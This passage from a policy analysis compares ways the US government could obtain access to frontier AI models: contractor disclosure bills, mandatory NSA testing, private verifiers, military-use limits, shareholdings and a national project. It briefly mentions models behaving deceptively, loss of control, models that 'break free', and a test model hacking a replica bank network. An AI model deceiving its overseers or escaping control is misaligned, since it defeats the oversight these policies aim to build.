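The government can also require companies to disclose information as a condition of its contracts. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat). Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices and who can access their model weights, and certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report a serious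 vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

Gillibrand had proposed the same two deadlines in June in Senate bill S.4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Its reporting clause covers any model a contractor has developed, whether or not the Pentagon is buying it. Reportable behaviour includes a "materially increased capability for cyber offense".

In the earlier example, a San Francisco company's unreleased model breaks into a replica of a bank's network overnight. If the company supplied a frontier model to the Pentagon, S.4656 would probably require it to report the result within a week. The Pentagon would pass the report to the NSA and Cyber Command and would have another week to notify Congress. Officials would learn of the result much earlier than they would from a test scheduled shortly before release.

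Neither bill covers a company without a Pentagon contract. Anthropic lost its agreement in 2026, so neither bill would have required it to report on a model like Mythos. A company could also avoid the Banks–Gillibrand bill by keeping its deals below $100 million.

These duties are legally sound as conditions of purchase, and they would cost a large developer little. But they might discourage candour, because S.4656 protects the trade secrets in a report without stopping the Pentagon from using the report as grounds for a supply-chain risk designation. A company that has watched what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to tell the same department that its model has behaved deceptively.

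### Mandatory access for the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) on 21 July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). His office presented it as part of a package that also covers data centres and consumer AI agents (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The bill would replace the voluntary early access in Trump's June order with a legal duty. Providers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting it on the market.

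King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes one option as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The NSA would offer security guidance, but the developer could ignore it, and the NSA could not block the release.

A developer that skipped the checkpoint would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale without the NSA's guidance. The minimum comes to about $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford, but the bill sets no maximum. The attorney general would first have to give the company seven days to comply, which would mean withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. The government could therefore put real pressure on a company that refused the test, but it would have no power over a model that it had tested and disliked.

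A new board inside NIST would develop the tests for deciding which models the law covers. Its members would come from several agencies, including the NSA and the Treasury, and from outside government, including AI companies. They would need security clearances and have to disclose their financial interests. This is a better safeguard than leaving the decision to the NSA's director, as the June order does.

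The bill's access clause does not say how long the NSA may keep a model's weights, how it must protect them, or whether it may use the model in its own operations. A law meant to let the NSA inspect models could therefore also let it use them. Congress could reduce that risk, and the risk of theft, by requiring the NSA to test models on developers' premises.

The uncertainty about the weights also matters legally. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could require companies to disclose trade secrets as a condition of selling pesticides, as long as they knew the terms in advance. In 2015 it refused to extend that reasoning to a programme that took part of farmers' raisin crops, because disclosing a product's hazards is different from handing over the product. Testing a model for hazards resembles the pesticide case. But if the NSA kept the weights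 and used them for its own work, the developer would have a decent argument that, like the raisin growers, it deserved compensation.

Another problem is that the duty, like the reviews under the voluntary framework, begins only when a company is preparing to sell a model, so it would miss trouble during internal use. King & Spalding adds that the bill has no procedure for disputes about test results and does not say what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days. The bill also directs the NSA to use resources from Executive Order 14110, which Trump has revoked. That is easy to fix, but it suggests that nobody has yet checked the text carefully.

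An earlier Senate bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, went further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory evaluation programme at the Energy Department, which could request code, training data and weights for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The energy secretary could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. Requiring approval protects companies from officials who want to widen their own powers, though Congress may be slow to respond when the technology changes.

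King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass before the session ends. Any that do not pass will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### Private auditors and the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have private organisations do most of the inspecting. Its sponsor is Republican Jay Obernolte, and its five original cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

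The bill's requirements grow with a company's size. A "large" developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also face assessments by verification organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Most of these requirements would not apply to smaller companies.

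The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to be strict, because Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The voluntary pledge that companies signed in September includes no comparable penalty. The standard for approval is vague. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that.

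Under this approach, officials would receive incident reports and verifiers' assessments but would not test the models themselves. Unlike S.5061, the bill covers internal use, by requiring a company's plan to explain how it decides whether to use a risky model in its own work. But the bill defines a "critical safety incident" as stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control or dangerous deception, so a planned test in which a model breaks into a replica network would not count.

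The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte and Trahan released the draft in June. It would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It would also put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That would make them harder for a new president to cancel than programmes that depend on an executive order. However, overriding state laws could leave the public knowing less about developers if the federal duties were weaker than the state ones.

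Progress on the FRONTIER Act has been slow. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still seeking a September committee session on the bill, along with new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since.

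### Rules from Congress on military use

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over two uses of AI that existing law does not clearly forbid. If Congress restricted those uses, a developer could accept a term allowing "any lawful use" without agreeing to them.

S.4656 would write strict versions of both of Anthropic's limits into law. The Defense Department could not use AI to track Americans inside the United States, map their contacts, assign them risk scores or build files on them. The bill makes exceptions for cybersecurity, specific threats to military personnel or property, and people who consent. It would also ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, with a few exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. The secretary could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress passed a resolution naming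 it, and that permission would expire after three years. The bill would separately ban using AI to choose nuclear targets or launch a nuclear weapon.

The surveillance rules have gaps. They bind the Defense Department, including the NSA, but not the FBI, the CIA or immigration agencies. They would stop the department from using AI to analyse purchased data for the "primary purpose" of evading legal protections, but an official can usually name some other purpose. Another clause forbids the department to use AI "solely on the basis of activity protected by the First Amendment" but doesn't say what it may not use AI to do.

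The bill would also slow the Pentagon down. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each high-consequence application in writing, after realistic testing and a legal review. Congress would get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category, though in extraordinary circumstances the secretary could notify it up to 48 hours afterwards. The bill requires approval for applications rather than for models, so it is unclear how often a new version of a model would need fresh approval. If every version did, the Pentagon could hardly meet its 30-day target for fielding new models.

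The Senate Armed Services Committee chose milder rules in June. Its draft of the defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of how they select targets. It would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would not ban its use in nuclear targeting. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

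The committee's text has the advantage of bipartisan support. Most of it came from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's contribution, which would keep humans in authority over lethal force.

The committee's rules might not change much, though. Their central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is already in a Pentagon directive that does not clearly define it, and OpenAI's published principles use nearly the same words. The Arms Control Association found the rules less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. They would therefore do more to address Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons than its objection to surveillance. The Pentagon office that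 would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions also faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

The committee's rules may not have survived negotiations with the House. Judging by the section headings, the procurement and research titles of the final text don't contain them, so any that remain are elsewhere in the bill. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* had urged Congress to include strong protections in the bill.

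Laws of this kind give the government no new access, but they could increase its use of models by removing a developer's reason to refuse. The Pentagon has argued all year that the law, not the supplier, should set the limits, so it would find it awkward to object on principle. It could reasonably object to particular restrictions.

### An industry self-regulatory body

Leading AI companies have suggested that they regulate themselves through an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has reportedly discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding.

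FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. An AI body without similar legal backing could discipline only the companies that chose to join.

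After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits the institute with improving safety, but part of its influence came from the possibility that it would call in the federal regulator, and frontier AI has no equivalent regulator.

An industry body could pay engineers well and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a statute. It would give the government access only if its rules required it to pass on dangerous findings. The largest companies might also write rules that suit themselves and that a start-up cannot afford to follow. Competitors that agreed to delay a product could face an antitrust lawsuit. A law giving the body official powers would solve some of these problems, but the courts would expect close government supervision. In 2024, for example,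 the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision.

### Government shareholdings

The federal government has recently become a more active investor. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and a month later the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed limits on the Pentagon's investments, with an oversight board and regular briefings (Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

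Buying shares in a frontier developer would be an expensive way to get access. One per cent of a company worth a trillion dollars would cost $10 billion, more than agencies had committed under all the federal AI contracts described earlier. The shares might not carry useful rights either. At Intel, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. An ordinary contract would give officials more information about a new model than shares held on those terms.

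A "golden share" can let the government direct a company without buying a large stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, President Trump obtained one with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. But the government had leverage because a foreign takeover needed its approval. An American-owned developer needs no such approval, so the government would have to demand shares in return for something else, such as a loan or an export licence.

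The main danger of a government stake in an AI developer is a conflict of interest. The government would own part of one company while awarding contracts and issuing licences to its competitors, and it would lose money whenever it delayed that company's products. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce favouritism, but the government would still profit from quick releases and have a reason to protect established companies from new ones.

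In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund that the CIA set up in 1999, makes better use of small investments. When it invests in a start-up, it usually also pays the company to adapt its product for intelligence agencies. The agencies get what they need mainly from that work rather than from the shares. The model suits young companies, but a leading developer has little use for such small sums.

### A national laboratory or a single national project

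The most interventionist option is for the government to build frontier AI itself or take control of the companies that do. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people at every intellectual task. Congress did not adopt the recommendation.

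The comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading because the commission mostly wanted to pay private companies. It asked Congress for long-term contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. It did not settle who would own the resulting model, so the government could spend enormous sums and still have to negotiate to use it.

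Other versions would give the government real control, such as Belfield's joint project with companies and allies, or a congressionally authorised takeover of a developer.

A government project would provide all five forms of access, at least in principle. Officials would know what the model could do because their own staff had built it. They could pause development for safety tests without worrying that an American company would overtake them. A single site would be easier to guard than several companies' offices. If AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear weapons, many people would rather have an elected government in charge of it than a few executives.

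The most immediate objection is cost, since Belfield expected the largest training runs to be very expensive. Staffing would also be difficult, because many foreign researchers could not easily get clearances and others might resign if the government took over their company. A project that spent two years hiring and building could fall behind the companies it was meant to replace. Taking over an existing developer would avoid the construction but make resignations more likely.

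Central control does not guarantee secrecy either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the atomic bomb while he was working on it. If all the country's best research were in one place, a single spy could do much more damage.

A national project could also provoke China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would act to stop the United States from gaining permanent superiority, possibly by sabotaging the project or attacking its data centres. China may already see private American developers as a threat, but an openly military project would be much harder to see as commercial.

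Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several competing companies can check one another, and a customer who distrusts one can use another. A president with sole control of the best models would face much weaker checks, especially if the project were too secret for most of Congress to examine.

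A more modest option is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The department is connecting the national laboratories' computers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science, with help from private companies. OpenAI had already agreed to install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer. These arrangements let government scientists use powerful AI without making the government responsible for the whole industry.

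### Leaving the gap open

Some people would leave the gap open. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that inventors should be free to proceed unless those who want to stop them can show a serious danger. On this view, a government that cannot easily command AI companies is an advantage the United States should keep.

The evidence partly supports this position, since American officials obtain a lot through agreements and lost capability when they used pressure in 2026. A company's right to refuse also gives officials a reason to offer fair terms.

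But the companies do not bear all the consequences of their decisions. If a developer does not disclose a dangerous capability, hospitals and power companies may be harmed. The companies' record of disclosure in 2026 was fairly good, but a new developer with less money and a worse reputation might behave differently. Thierer's argument is therefore more persuasive against forcing a company to build or supply something than against requiring it to report a serious danger.

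### Limits on the executive

Other critics think the government needs clearer rules for the powers it already has. On 4 August the Office of Senator Warner published a letter in which senators complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and warned that Chinese alternatives would look cheaper and more predictable. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks the administration to explain within 30 days how, and by what standards, it limits access to advanced models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports similar complaints from lawmakers about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

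These senators are not against government action. Warner would require every frontier developer to give the NSA access.

Congress could let the government block a release for a short period, perhaps two weeks, if officials gave the developer their unclassified evidence. To extend the block, officials would have to persuade a judge, who could examine any secret evidence in private. Congress could also narrow the definition of supply-chain risk so that it covers sabotage but not an openly stated limit on a product's use. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process of roughly this kind.

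Defenders of broad executive power can argue that officials may need to act on a dangerous model before a court can rule. That is a good reason to let officials act first, but not to exempt them from justifying their actions afterwards. Limits on what officials can do might also bring the government more information, because a developer that knows how a report can and cannot be used has less to fear from making one.

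S.5061 would require developers to give the NSA access but leave Commerce able to send another private letter, so it would not provide these limits. A developer could hand over its weights, follow all of the NSA's advice, and still lose its model for unpublished reasons.

### The options compared

| Option | Access added | Legal basis and status | Speed and willingness | Guards against abuse | Support and opposition |
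|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier contracting and staff exchanges | Use | Mostly existing law; some changes in the defence bill | Faster fielding; participation stays voluntary | Weaker purchasing checks; needs conflict-of-interest rules | Little opposition in principle |
| Reports from contractors | Disclosure | Contract terms; both bills pending | Small burden; some companies may report less candidly | S.4656 protects trade secrets and notifies Congress | Banks–Gillibrand bill has a sponsor from each party |
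| NSA access under S.5061 | Inspection, possibly use | New law; pending | At least 21 days before release; developers may resist handing over weights | Expert board, but no clear limits on the NSA's use of weights | Warner in favour; unlikely to pass this session |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure; inspection by private verifiers | New law; pending | Annual audits; spares small companies | Licensed verifiers and published plans | Sponsors from both parties; a safety group thought the wider draft too weak |
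| Rules on military use | None directly; may remove a reason to refuse use | New law; S.4656 pending, fate of the Senate committee's rules unclear | Slower approval, perhaps more willing suppliers | Human supervision and, in S.4656, notice to Congress | Mostly Democratic proposals; Republicans accepted a milder version |
| Industry self-regulation | Inspection by a private body | Agreement among companies, or a new law; only a proposal | Light burden for companies that help write the rules | Weak without a federal supervisor | Leading companies in favour; Treasury reportedly interested |
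| Government shareholdings | Ownership; other forms only if the terms include them | Negotiated deals; Senate committee has proposed limits | Little delay, but rivals may distrust the government | Proposed oversight board for Pentagon investments | Administration has bought stakes in other industries |
| National project | All five forms in principle | New law and very large funding; not adopted | High risk of disruption and resignations | Depends on Congress; concentrates power | Review commission backed a version; Hendrycks, Hadshar and their co-authors opposed |
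| Leaving the gap open | None | No change needed | No new burden | Companies' right to refuse | Advocates of light regulation |
| Limits on the executive | None directly; may encourage disclosure | New law; no enacted framework | More predictable for companies | Evidence, deadlines and court review | Several senators and Anthropic want clearer rules |
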